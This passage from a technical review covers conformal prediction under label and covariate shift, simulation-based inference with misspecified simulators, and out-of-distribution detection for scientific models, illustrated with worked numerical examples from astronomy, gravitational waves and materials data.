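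If the new frequency is unknown, the classifier's outputs can provide an estimate. Suppose the classifier labels as young 80% of young stars, 20% of old stars, and 26% of stars in the new field. If a share $\pi$ of the field is young, then $0.8\pi + 0.2(1-\pi) = 0.26$, which gives $\pi = 0.1$. With 1,000 stars, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. A weak classifier that labels 55% of young stars and 45% of old stars as young would give a standard error of about 16 points, too large for the estimate to be useful.

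For label shift, conformal prediction can use the ratio $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$ as its weight. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles both covariate shift and label shift with the same method. The new case's class is unknown, so the method tries each class in turn, gives the new case that class's weight, and keeps the class in the prediction set if its score is below the weighted threshold.

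Choosing the wrong assumption can leave the error in place. In two of the AstraZeneca assays, the share of desirable compounds changed greatly while their chemical structures hardly did. Importance weights based on structure would have been close to 1, so they would have corrected almost nothing.

### When answers arrive later

Some models get regular feedback. A model might predict a river's flow each day from satellite images and rain gauges, with the measured flow arriving the next day. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this feedback to adjust the intervals without estimating the shift. If $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate used to set the interval on day $t$, the update is

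$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and widens the next interval. A success raises it by 0.001.

The long-run guarantee comes from adding up the updates over $T$ days:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

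The value of $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. When it is below 0, the interval is infinite and always contains the true value, so $\alpha_t$ rises. When it is above 1, the interval is empty and never contains the true value, so $\alpha_t$ falls. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, coverage over 1,000 days must lie between 88.9% and 99.1%, however the river changes.

This guarantee applies only to average coverage, so a long stretch of good coverage can offset a stretch of poor coverage. Suppose the interval widths come from a fixed calibration set with Gaussian errors, and errors in the dry season are half as large as in that set. The updates raise $\alpha_t$ to about 0.41, which narrows the intervals until they cover 90% of days. When the floods come, errors become twice as large as in the calibration set, and coverage drops to 32%. Coverage takes about 70 days to recover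 to 59% and about 110 days to reach 80%, by which time the floods may be over.

A step size of 0.05 would make the recovery five times faster, but the intervals would become erratic. Starting from $\alpha_t = 0.1$, three misses in a row would make the next interval infinite. Late measurements add to the delay. If each one takes a month to arrive, a month of floods will pass before the intervals begin to adjust.

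Gibbs and Candès' original paper also gives a result for shorter periods. Its successor, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), points out that this result assumes that the size of the shift is known, the data follow a hidden Markov model, and the prediction model is never refitted. The newer method drops these assumptions and adapts to the size of the shift, but its bound on short-term error translates into coverage only if coverage changes smoothly with $\alpha_t$.

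### How much coverage a shift can cost

When no correction is possible, the distance between the two populations still limits the damage. The total variation distance $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a fixed model and interval width, "the interval contains the truth" is such an event, so

$$\text{coverage in the target} \ge \text{coverage in the labelled population} - d.$$

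In the galaxy example, $d$ is 0.8, so the bound guarantees only 10% coverage, while actual coverage is 50%. The distance between the two error distributions gives a tighter bound. With Gaussian errors in each group, that distance is 0.41 and the bound is 49%. But anyone who can measure the target errors already has the labels needed to correct the intervals.

Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2023) proved a more general bound for conformal prediction with weights $w_i$ fixed in advance:

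$$\Pr\{Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\} \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\;d_{\text{TV}}\big(R(Z),R(Z^{i})\big).$$

Here $Z$ is the full list of cases, $Z^i$ is the same list with the new case and calibration case $i$ swapped, and $R$ turns a list of cases into a list of errors. If a population drifts slowly, giving recent cases more weight reduces the possible loss, because their errors have nearly the same distribution as the new case's error. As with any weighting, this reduces the effective number of cases.

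### Where weighting fails

Weighting cannot correct for target cases that have no labelled counterparts. If none of the 1,000 labelled galaxies were faint, the weighted estimate of coverage would be based only on bright ones and could still be 95%. A high effective sample size does not rule out this problem, because it measures only how evenly the weights are spread over the labelled cases. Izbicki and colleagues avoided the problem by restricting the target to galaxies within the range of the labelled data, so their results do not apply to galaxies outside it.

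Selection that depends on the unknown answer is harder to detect. Suppose half the galaxies with a certain brightness and colour are near and half are distant, and astronomers obtain reliable redshifts for 90% of the near ones but only 10% of the distant ones. Of these labelled galaxies, 90% are near. A weight based on brightness and colour is the same for both groups, so the model still gives each such galaxy a 90% chance of being near when the correct figure is 50%.

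Real surveys have this problem. Moretti and colleagues note that reliable redshifts are scarce between about 1.4 and 2.5, where a useful emission line has moved out of the visible range. They are also harder to obtain for galaxies that no longer form stars. *Euclid* (2025), on calibrating redshifts for the Euclid space telescope, shows that labelled and target galaxies in the same small range of colours can have different redshift distributions. Valença and colleagues point out that no test can rule out such a difference without labels from the target.

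Weights also become unstable when the input is a large embedding. If $d$ independent Gaussian features each have a standard deviation of 1 and shift by 0.1, the effective share of the sample is $e^{-0.01d}$. That is 95% for five features. For the 768 features of the AION-1 embedding used in the galaxy comparison, it is 0.05%, or about five effective cases out of 10,000. The loss may be smaller in real embeddings, whose features are correlated, but a classifier can still separate two populations almost perfectly by combining many tiny differences.

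Tibshirani and colleagues note that the weights depend on only a few quantities if those quantities cause the shift and the distribution of the other measurements given those quantities stays the same. When astronomers choose galaxies for spectra by brightness alone, for example, they can compute the weights from brightness instead of the whole embedding. Leaving out a quantity that also affected the choice, such as colour, would bias the result.

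### When a few hundred labels are better

Measuring coverage on labels from a random sample of the target requires none of these assumptions. In the bright-and-faint example, about 123 such labels would measure coverage as precisely as the 1,000 weighted ones. With 300, the standard error at 90% coverage would be 1.7 points instead of 2.7. For the quasars, 217 random labels would have given the same precision as the fully weighted test set of 13,538.

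The effective sample size helps decide between weighting the old cases and labeling new ones from the target population. If weighting leaves 5,000 effective cases and the covariate-shift assumption is credible, 300 new labels add little precision. The new labels are the better choice if weighting leaves only 100 effective cases, or if labels were easier to obtain for some answers than for others. More cases from the old population cannot remove a bias caused by a false assumption, but 300 target labels would usually reveal a five-point error in coverage.

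The new labels are usually most useful for calibration. Developers can train on the large biased set, then run ordinary split conformal prediction on the target sample, which guarantees average coverage even if the model is biased. A few hundred labels are enough to set a single threshold, or one for each of two or three broad groups, while a local PIT correction needs thousands. The sample must include the difficult cases. If astronomers choose 300 faint galaxies at random but obtain redshifts only for the 200 with strong emission lines, the new calibration set has the same kind of selection bias as the old one.

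## Moving from simulated to real measurements

Collecting even 300 labelled cases is sometimes impossible. Nobody has sampled the atmosphere of a planet around another star, so a network that estimates the composition of such an atmosphere has to learn from simulated planets. The network's intervals are correct for real planets only if the simulator, its noise and its population of planets are close enough to reality.

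### Why scientists train on simulations

A physical model can predict a planet's spectrum from the properties of its atmosphere, but inferring those properties from a spectrum takes conventional methods hours or days per planet. In *Neural posterior estimation for exoplanetary atmospheric retrieval*, Vasist, Rozet and colleagues (2023) drew 12 million sets of 16 atmospheric parameters and computed a spectrum at 379 wavelengths for each. They trained a network on these simulations to output the distribution of the parameters given a spectrum. Once trained, the network takes a few seconds for a new planet.

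This kind of training works even when the likelihood $p(x \mid \theta)$ of measurements $x$ given parameters $\theta$ has no usable formula, because the simulator only has to run forwards.

The network is trained only on simulated spectra. It returns a distribution for any spectrum, and nothing in the training makes that distribution wider when the spectrum is unlike the simulated ones. For simplicity, Vasist and colleagues gave the simulated noise the same standard deviation at every wavelength. If the noise in a real spectrum varies with wavelength, a network trained this way will rely too heavily on the noisier parts.

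### An offset the simulator leaves out

A network can also be confidently wrong about data that look perfectly ordinary. Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, give an example with a constant offset, which is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a quantity $\theta$ follows $N(0,1)$ across a population, and an instrument takes $N$ readings of each object with independent noise $\varepsilon_i$ of variance 1. The real instrument reads 0.5 too high, but the simulator leaves this out:

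$$x_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i \quad\text{(simulated)}, \qquad y_i = \theta + 0.5 + \varepsilon_i \quad\text{(real)}.$$

A perfectly trained network returns the simulator's exact posterior, with mean $\sum_i y_i/(N+1)$ and variance $1/(N+1)$. On held-out simulations, its rank histogram is flat and its 90% intervals cover 90% of true values. On real data, the intervals are centred too high by $0.5N/(N+1)$. The third column below gives the resulting coverage. The last column gives the coverage when the instrument has no offset but the real population has a mean of 0.5 instead of 0.

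| Readings per object | Coverage on simulations | Real coverage, instrument reads 0.5 too high | Real coverage, population mean 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| 4 | 90% | 77% | 89% |
| 9 | 90% | 59% | 90% |
| 25 | 90% | 21% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | Under 0.1% | 90% |

Extra readings make the offset more harmful, because the intervals shrink while the bias approaches 0.5. But they make the wrong population less harmful, because the prior has less influence on the answer. The two faults produce exactly the same distribution of real readings, so without labels nobody can tell whether the intervals from 100 readings almost always contain the true value or almost always miss it.

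### Three faults and the tests for them

Real coverage can fail because the network approximates the simulator's posterior badly, because the simulator is wrong, or because the prior does not fit the real population. Each fault needs its own test:

| Fault | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Poor approximation by the network | Ranks and coverage on held-out simulations; importance weights if the likelihood is computable | Errors in the simulator or prior |
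| Wrong simulator | Real measurements of objects with known $\theta$, compared with simulations at the same $\theta$ | Errors at values of $\theta$ with no labelled objects |
| Wrong prior | True values from a random sample of the real population, compared with the prior | Errors in the simulator |

Two weaker tests need no labels. One is the posterior predictive check, in which scientists draw parameters from the posterior, simulate new measurements and compare them with the real one. This can reveal that no parameter setting makes the simulator realistic. For example, Ruhlmann and colleagues simulate a pendulum without friction, which cannot reproduce a real pendulum's shrinking swings. But the simulator passes the check in the offset example, because a larger $\theta$ has exactly the same effect on the measurements as the offset.

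The other test averages the posteriors of many real objects. If the network, simulator and prior are all correct, the average equals the prior. With 100 readings per object, the average posterior in the example is centred near 0.5 instead of 0. This shows that there is a problem, but not whether the instrument or the population caused it.

A wrong prior is the easiest fault to correct once the real population is known. Scientists can weight each posterior sample by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, as in the correction for label shift. This works only if the samples cover the values common in the new population.

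### Importance sampling after the network

When the likelihood can be computed, importance sampling can correct a poor approximation by reweighting the network's samples. The software behind the eclipsing-binary system does this.

Barret and Dupourqué (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with neural posterior estimation applied to X-ray spectral fitting*, use it for spectra from X-ray telescopes. The telescope counts photons in energy bins, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution. If parameters $\theta$ predict $m_j(\theta)$ photons in bin $j$ and the telescope records $x_j$, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

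$$\log p(x \mid \theta) = \sum_j \big[\,x_j \log m_j(\theta) - m_j(\theta)\,\big].$$

An autoencoder first compresses the 2,000 to 3,000 bins of a high-resolution spectrum to 64 numbers, and the network estimates the posterior from those. Training takes several rounds, each with new simulations closer to the observed spectrum. The weights given to the network's samples then use the likelihood of the full spectrum, so they can also correct for information lost in compression, provided the samples cover the right region.

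After weighting, the posteriors were statistically indistinguishable from those of nested sampling, a conventional method, and the whole analysis ran more than ten times faster on a laptop. Barret and Dupourqué emphasize that they validated the method on real observations from three telescopes. But both methods used the same physical model and description of each telescope, so if a telescope collects fewer low-energy photons than described, both give the same wrong answer.

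*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) also uses the weights as a diagnostic, by calculating the sample efficiency, which is the effective sample size as a share of the number of samples. It is 100% when the network matches the simulator's posterior exactly. For 42 black-hole mergers, the median was 10.9% with one signal model and 4.4% with another. On one event, the largest difference between the network and a conventional analysis in the distribution of any single parameter was 0.053 nats. Weighting reduced the largest difference to 0.002 nats, about the level at which researchers in the field treat two results as indistinguishable.

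Low efficiency can reveal unusual data, because a network tends to approximate the posterior badly for data unlike its training set. A recording that contained a burst of detector noise and no signal had an efficiency of about 0.001%. For one real event with a similar burst, the efficiency was 0.1% or 0.4%, depending on the signal model. But efficiency was also low for an event near the edge of the mass range used in training, so a low value does not identify the cause.

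High efficiency does not indicate whether the likelihood is right. In the offset example, the perfect network has an efficiency of 100%, but its coverage with 100 readings is below 0.1%.

### Giving the network the measured noise

Scientists can measure some differences between simulated and real data and pass them to the network. The noise in gravitational-wave detectors drifts during an observing run and drops after upgrades, but they can estimate its spectrum $S_n$ around the time of each event. DINGO, the network that Dax and colleagues used, takes this spectrum as an extra input and returns $q(\theta \mid d, S_n)$ for data $d$.

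In the earlier example of an instrument whose noise doubles, the correct estimate changes from $0.8x$ to $0.5x$. The reading $x$ alone doesn't determine which estimate is correct, but a network that also receives the noise level can learn both. The training set has to include the noise levels that will occur, but not necessarily in the right proportions.

Wildberger, Dax and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference*, use this property to prepare for future noise. They describe each noise spectrum as a smooth background plus narrow lines, and fit this description to spectra from an earlier observing run. They then shift the background to match a single spectrum from the start of the new run and broaden the distribution to allow for later changes. The table compares three versions of DINGO by how far their posteriors were from reference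 posteriors, in thousandths of a nat:

| Noise spectra used for training | Simulated signals | Real events |
|---|---|---|
| Real spectra from the whole run of about a year | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Synthetic spectra | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Real spectra from the first four days | 19.1 | 2.7 |

The figures for real events exclude one of the 37, on which all three networks did badly. The four-day network had only 100 noise spectra per detector, versus 50,000 for the synthetic set, so the smaller amount of data may explain part of its disadvantage. But on simulated signals it started out about as accurate as the others and got much worse as the noise drifted, which suggests that the shift was the main cause.

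The reference posteriors assume that the noise is Gaussian and keeps the same spectrum throughout each event, so the comparison does not show how well any version handles a sudden burst of noise.

### Repairs for a wrong simulator

When nobody can measure the difference directly, a repair needs real data, an assumption about the error, or both. The main options differ in what they require:

| Repair | Real data | Main assumption |
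|---|---|---|
| Learned error model | Many unlabelled measurements | The chosen kind of error can describe the gap |
| RoPE | A few labelled cases and a batch of new measurements | The simulated version of a measurement contains everything the real one reveals about $\theta$ |
| Flow-matching correction | A few labelled cases | The labelled cases represent the target |
| Text-guided correction | Measurements with text and matched simulations | The text indicates how the simulator is wrong |
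| Inference about the best fit | Many independent measurements that share one $\theta$ | The best-fitting value is the quantity of interest |

### Learning an error model without labels

O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, treat each real measurement as a simulated one with an added error:

$$p(x_{\text{real}} \mid x, \theta) = N\big(x_{\text{real}};\, x,\, \Sigma(\theta)\big).$$

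One network learns the simulator's likelihood from 100,000 simulations. The method then fits the error covariance $\Sigma$ and the posterior network together, so that simulations with added error resemble 10,000 unlabelled real measurements. Finally, it adds the learned error to simulated data and fine-tunes the posterior network on the result.

The method was tested on four problems with deliberate differences between training and test data. The scores summarize coverage, which is how often the predicted intervals contain the true value, across all confidence levels. Zero is ideal, negative values mean overconfidence, and positive values mean the predicted distributions are too wide. If the score is the average gap between actual and stated coverage, as it appears to be, intervals that never contained the true value would score −0.5.

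| Problem | Difference in the test data | Ordinary network | Fixed error model | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour growth | Cells missing from tumour cores | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | Some weekend cases reported on Mondays | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | Noise of 20% instead of 5% | −0.45 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stellar spectra | Stars from a metal-poor stream | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

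The fixed error model adds the same kind of noise to every training set, and it worked only when that noise suited the problem. The learned error model was never overconfident, but on the pendulum its distributions were clearly too wide and its typical error was about 50% larger than the ordinary network's. In the stellar problem, the simulator was correct and only the population was different. The ordinary network was also trained on few simulated spectra like those of the stream, so its poor result may come from both a wrong prior and a poor approximation. Training on thousands of spectra from the stream could help with both.

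The error model is centred on zero, so it has to treat a constant offset as random error. In the offset example with 100 readings, the best fit is an error shared by all readings of an object, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This raises coverage from under 0.1% to 94% but makes the intervals about 4.6 times as wide. If the population had shifted instead, the data would be the same and the method would widen the intervals just as much, even though their coverage was already 90%.

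O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled data cannot be used to determine which explanation of the gap between simulated and real measurements is correct. They suggest other error models, including offsets, when scientists know what kind of error to expect. Their method was stable with more than 100 unlabelled measurements but had poor coverage with very few.

### Correcting with a few labelled cases

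Labelled real cases can separate an offset from a change in population. Suppose ten objects in the example have known values of $\theta$ and 100 readings each. The average difference between readings and true values estimates the offset with a standard error of about 0.03. Subtracting this estimate from the readings restores coverage to 88% without widening the intervals. Ten cases are enough only because the error is known to be constant, and more flexible corrections would need more cases.

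RoPE, which Wehenkel and colleagues published in 2025, learns how real measurements correspond to simulated ones. As *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes it, the method runs the simulator at the known parameters of each labelled case, which gives pairs of real and simulated measurements. It uses these pairs to fine-tune the network that produces the embeddings. It then compares a batch of new real measurements with fresh simulations and uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set to the other, to give each real measurement a weighted set of simulated counterparts. The final posterior is the weighted average of the counterparts' posteriors:

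$$p(\theta \mid y) = \int p(\theta \mid x)\,p(x \mid y)\,dx.$$

This formula is exact only if the real measurement $y$ provides no further information about $\theta$ once its simulated counterpart $x$ is known. Ruhlmann and colleagues point out that this condition fails when the simulator ignores one of the parameters, because the real data then contain information about that parameter that the simulations lack. RoPE also needs a batch of new measurements at once, a restriction that *Inductive Domain Transfer* removes.

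Ruhlmann and colleagues' own method avoids the independence assumption by using two learned transformations. The first moves the real measurement towards the simulated ones, so that the original network can produce an initial set of posterior samples. The second moves those samples towards the true values in the labelled cases, so it can correct errors that remain after the first. When tested alone, the first transformation recovered the right posterior when the independence assumption held and got worse as the assumption failed.

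Ruhlmann and colleagues used 50,000 simulations and between 10 and 1,000 labelled cases for each of four tasks. Two were artificial, and two used real laboratory equipment. In the laboratory tasks, the network had to infer the angle of a hatch in a small wind tunnel from pressure readings, and the colour of a light source and the effect of two polarizers from camera images. They report that their method consistently outperformed the alternatives, and that its advantage was especially clear on the laboratory tasks when labels were scarce.

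The results for calibration are more mixed. On one artificial task with few labels, RoPE had flatter rank histograms. Ruhlmann and colleagues attribute this to RoPE's posteriors staying close to the prior, which passes a rank test without being useful. Their own calibration improved with more labelled cases. (Their appendix swaps the meanings of the histogram shapes for posteriors that are too narrow and too wide.)

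The rank tests used 1,000 labelled cases, but the method is most attractive when only 10 or 50 are available. A laboratory with 50 would have to split them between fitting the correction and checking it, and even using all 50 for the check would give only a rough estimate of coverage.

### Text as a clue to the error

Scientists sometimes have a written record of the conditions behind a measurement. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *MA-SBI*, use such text to correct the measurement before the network receives it. If $z$ is the text and $\hat\delta(z)$ the predicted error, the corrected posterior is

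$$\tilde q(\theta \mid y, z) = \hat q\big(\theta \mid y - \hat\delta(z)\big).$$

For example, if a note records that an observation came from a new detector, the method could use it to choose which offset to subtract. The text does not have to contain any information about $\theta$ itself.

The gain depends on how informative the text is about the error. In a one-dimensional Gaussian problem, Arunkumar and colleagues prove that the correction can remove at most a fraction $1 - e^{-2I}$ of the squared error the offset adds, where $I$ is the mutual information between the offset and the text. With $I = 0.5$ nats, the limit is 63%. Their statement that uninformative text cannot do harm applies to the best possible correction. In one of their experiments, a correction learned from limited data made results worse when the text carried less than about 0.5 nats of information.

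Arunkumar and colleagues say the method needs no known parameter values, but its standard training requires a simulation run with the same inputs that produced each real measurement, and those inputs normally include $\theta$. In the benchmarks, they created the "real" data by adding a fixed shift to simulated data, so matched pairs were already available. For cases without matched pairs, they offer a version that matches the distributions of real and simulated data under each condition. That version cannot distinguish an offset from a change in population, the same ambiguity that affects a learned error model.

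On a model of human decision times, the method performed as well as an ideal network, while RoPE closed 80% of the gap between an uncorrected network and the ideal one. RoPE did much better than the method on the epidemic with delayed weekend reports. The main comparison used a simplified version of RoPE and only four conditions, each with its own description, so the text was little more than a label for the condition.

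For real COVID data, a variant that averages over many possible corrections reduced the average negative log-likelihood of the observations from 6.93 to 3.16. This is a better fit, but it does not show that the inferred parameters are closer to the truth, since the wrong values of $\theta$ fit the data perfectly in the offset example.

### What "the true parameter" means

All these corrections assume that $\theta$ has a true value outside the simulator. The hatch in the wind tunnel has a real angle, whether or not any simulation reproduces the pressure readings. Other parameters exist only in the simulator. For example, an epidemic model may use a single infection rate for a whole country, although real rates differ between people and places. If no setting of the model matches the data, such a parameter may have no true value to recover.

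Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, define the target as the setting whose distribution $p_\theta$ is closest to the real one, $p$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta d(p_\theta, p).$$

This value depends on the measure of distance $d$. Suppose the simulator produces $N(\theta, 1)$, while 90% of real readings follow $N(0,1)$ and 10% are faulty and follow $N(10,1)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which underlies maximum likelihood, gives $\theta^* = 1$, the mean of all the readings. The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the densities, gives a value very close to 0 because the faulty readings barely affect it. Tomaselli and colleagues prefer the Hellinger distance and two other robust measures for this reason.

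Tomaselli and colleagues also explain why the usual confidence sets fail. The standard method tests each candidate value and keeps those the data do not reject. When the simulator is wrong, every candidate is false, so with enough data the tests may reject them all. Tomaselli and colleagues instead compare how well the candidates fit relative to one another, which does not require any of them to fit perfectly. The resulting confidence sets are valid for $\theta^*$ under weak conditions. They also suggest making the simulator's distribution more flexible by adding parameters, which can reduce the mismatch itself.

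A confidence set that is valid for $\theta^*$ may not be what a scientist needs, because it can miss the object's real $\theta$. In the offset example, the best-fitting value is $\theta + 0.5$ under any of these distances. With 100 readings, a valid 90% confidence set for that value would almost never contain $\theta$.

### Coverage at every parameter value

Even with a perfect simulator, analysts can choose between intervals that cover the truth 90% of the time on average over the prior and intervals that do so at every true value. Bayesian 90% intervals are the first kind. Suppose again that $\theta$ follows $N(0,1)$ and an instrument takes one reading $y$ with noise of variance 1 and no offset. The Bayesian interval is $y/2 \pm 1.16$, which covers the truth 98% of the time when $\theta = 0$ but only 63% of the time when $\theta = 2$. The interval $y \pm 1.645$ covers the truth 90% of the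 time at every value of $\theta$, but is 41% wider.

Good average coverage may be enough for a catalogue of many stars whose population is well known. But cosmologists can observe only one universe, with one matter density, so good average coverage over simulated universes does not establish whether the method works for the real one.

To guarantee coverage at every value of $\theta$, scientists can choose a statistic $T(x, \theta)$ that is large when the data fit $\theta$ poorly. For each candidate value of $\theta$, they simulate many datasets, find the threshold $q_\theta$ that $T$ exceeds in only 10% of them, and keep the candidate if $T$ for the real data is no larger than $q_\theta$. When there are many parameters, repeating this for every combination of their values takes a lot of computation.

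*RECAP* (Tang and Allen, 2026) reduces the computation by sharing simulations between candidates for which $T$ has the same or nearly the same distribution, even if their parameters are very different. In one example, the task is to recover a 20 × 20 matrix of rank two from noisy data. The distribution of the error depends only on the matrix's two nonzero singular values, so RECAP can group simulations by two numbers instead of 400. When no such summary is known, RECAP learns one from separate simulations, aiming to preserve the whole distribution of $T$ because a summary that preserves only the average could miss changes in the tail that determines $q_\theta$. In the matrix example, RECAP's coverage and power nearly matched those obtained by calibrating each candidate separately.

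RECAP assumes that the real data come from the simulator at some value of $\theta$. If the instrument in the example has the unmodelled offset of 0.5 and takes 100 readings, then at every $\theta$ the interval contains the true value in 90% of simulations but in less than 0.1% of real experiments.

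## Deciding when to withhold or flag a prediction

Every correction described so far assumes something about where a new measurement comes from. A system in regular use also needs a way to detect measurements that break that assumption, called out-of-distribution detection, and its operators need a rule for handling them. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks and flags those that score above a threshold.

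### Four warning signals

| Signal | What the detector computes | Harmful shift it can miss | Harmless input it can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far the input or its embedding lies from the nearest training cases | A difference that the embedding discards | A rare object that the model predicts well |
| Density | How probable the input is under a distribution fitted to the training data | A blank or averaged measurement near the peak | A legitimate input in a thinly populated region |
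| Reconstruction error | How badly a network rebuilds the input after compressing it | An unfamiliar but smooth input | A familiar input with heavy noise |
| Physical consistency | How far the prediction departs from a known law | Wrong answers that obey the law | A correct answer where the law is only approximate |

Distance from the training data can flag an unfamiliar input only if the space it is measured in preserves what makes that input different. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on dogs. The features that separate cats from vehicles also fit dogs, so the embeddings of cats and dogs overlapped. A standard distance score was higher for a dog than for a familiar image only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Raw measurements keep such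 differences, but they also keep irrelevant ones, which can hide a small but important change.

Density depends on the scale used to express the data. Suppose the natural logarithm of the training stars' brightness follows $N(0,1)$. On the logarithmic scale, stars one standard deviation above and below the mean have equal density, but on the linear scale the fainter one has 7.4 times the density of the brighter one. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that density gives the best possible detector when unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space, but inputs spread evenly on the logarithmic scale are spread unevenly on the linear one.

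High density can also be a sign of trouble. With 100 independent standard normal features, familiar inputs lie about 10 units from the mean, but the density is highest at the mean itself. If a software fault replaced each spectrum with the average spectrum, a test that flags only low-density inputs would miss it.

Reconstruction methods are simple but struggle with noisy, high-dimensional or time-dependent data, according to *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026). In the FAIR Universe detection phase, the autoencoder baseline did worse than the power spectrum.

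Physical-consistency tests examine the prediction instead of the input. A star's luminosity is proportional to the square of its radius and the fourth power of its temperature, so predictions of all three should satisfy that relation. They can still be wrong when they do. If the predicted radius is correct but the temperature is 5% too low, a luminosity 19% too low satisfies the relation. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to the company's software for physical simulation, warns that a large violation makes a prediction suspect but a small one does not show that it is right.

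The model's own confidence is no more reliable. When Li and colleagues set confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones were accepted too.

### Detectors on materials data

Developers validated most of these detectors on image classifiers. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 of them on graph neural networks that predict a material's properties from its atomic structure. The study held out one kind of material at a time, such as nitrides or cubic crystals, and applied the detectors to the networks' embeddings. Across 264 combinations of property, network and held-out group, the best detector ranked an unfamiliar material above a familiar one only 53% of the time.

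Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both groups to test whether the embeddings contained the difference between them. For refractive index and shear modulus, the classifier averaged 60%, so the embeddings held some information that most detectors missed, but it clearly beat chance in only 32 of 116 settings. For the other three properties, it stayed at about 50% even when the materials' compositions differed substantially, so a better detector would have little information to use.

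These results measure how well a detector recognises a new kind of material, rather than how well it recognises a bad prediction. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's error was no larger on the held-out group than on familiar materials, so no alarm was needed. Where the error grew, the best detector usually performed better the more it grew. A doubling of the error went with a gain of about 18 percentage points, though with a lot of scatter.

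### How a joint embedding hides a fault

A distance in a joint embedding combines variation from every modality, so normal variation in a large modality can hide a fault in a small one. In Hough and Bloom's system for eclipsing binaries, the joint embedding has 592 numbers, 64 of which come from the spectral energy distribution (SED). Suppose all 592 are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and an instrument calibration error shifts each of the SED's numbers by 0.7. With a threshold that gives 5% false alarms, the joint distance detects the fault in about 23% of cases, while a distance computed from the SED's numbers alone detects it in 76%. Checking the light curves, SED and metadata separately produces more false alarms in total, but if the thresholds are made strict enough to keep that total at 5%, the SED check still detects the fault in about 60% of cases.

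Training can also make a network rely too little on one modality. Long, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection*, studied networks that find manufacturing defects from colour images and depth maps. The networks learned at a similar rate from either modality alone, but when they were trained on both, one modality dominated from early in training. Slowing learning from the dominant modality raised a detection score only from 95.4 to 96.1, so the imbalance did little harm on intact data, but it could do more when the dominant modality fails. *RobustA* (2025) reports that detectors built on joined embeddings deteriorate sharply when a modality is corrupted or missing.

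Another approach compares the fused prediction with the predictions from each modality. Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, found that a weighted sum of the single-modality outputs reproduced the fused output almost exactly on familiar video clips (correlation 0.998), but less closely on unfamiliar ones. A detector that combined this mismatch with two older signals ranked unfamiliar clips above familiar ones 89% of the time, compared with 86% for the best earlier method. Like the disagreement scores used for conflicting measurements, the mismatch can miss an error that all the modalities share, and it can also flag a legitimate difference between them. Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a robot's grip that slips slightly, which changes the force readings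 but not the camera image.

### Predicting the worst error from distance

An alarm does not say how wrong a prediction might be. Cherif, Kattenborn and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Assessment in Deep Learning-based Plant Trait Retrievals from Hyperspectral data*, use distance to estimate that directly. Their network predicts six plant traits, such as nitrogen content and leaf area, from reflected light in hundreds of narrow wavelength bands. Their method, Dis_UN, has four steps:

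1. Train the network 50 times, leaving out one of 50 datasets each time, and record the errors on the omitted dataset.
2. For each omitted sample, find the 50 nearest training samples and take the median distance, once between spectra and once between embeddings.
3. For each trait, fit a quantile regression that predicts the 95th percentile of the absolute error from the two distances.
4. For a new pixel, compute both distances and report the predicted percentile as a worst-case error.

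Cherif and colleagues compared Dis_UN with dropout and two kinds of ensemble, after multiplying those methods' standard deviations by 1.96. They conclude that Dis_UN tends to overestimate the error on vegetation from omitted datasets, but their measure compares the stated uncertainty with the root-mean-square error, which a correct 95% bound should exceed. If errors are Gaussian, a perfect bound scores 0.49 on this measure, and Dis_UN scored 0.44 to 0.53. The plain ensemble's best score, 0.12, implies a "95%" bound that contains only about two-thirds of the errors, even though the measure treats lower scores as better. In a separate check, Dis_UN's bounds contained about 95% of errors, but that check split the data by sample, so fitting and test cases could come from the same dataset.

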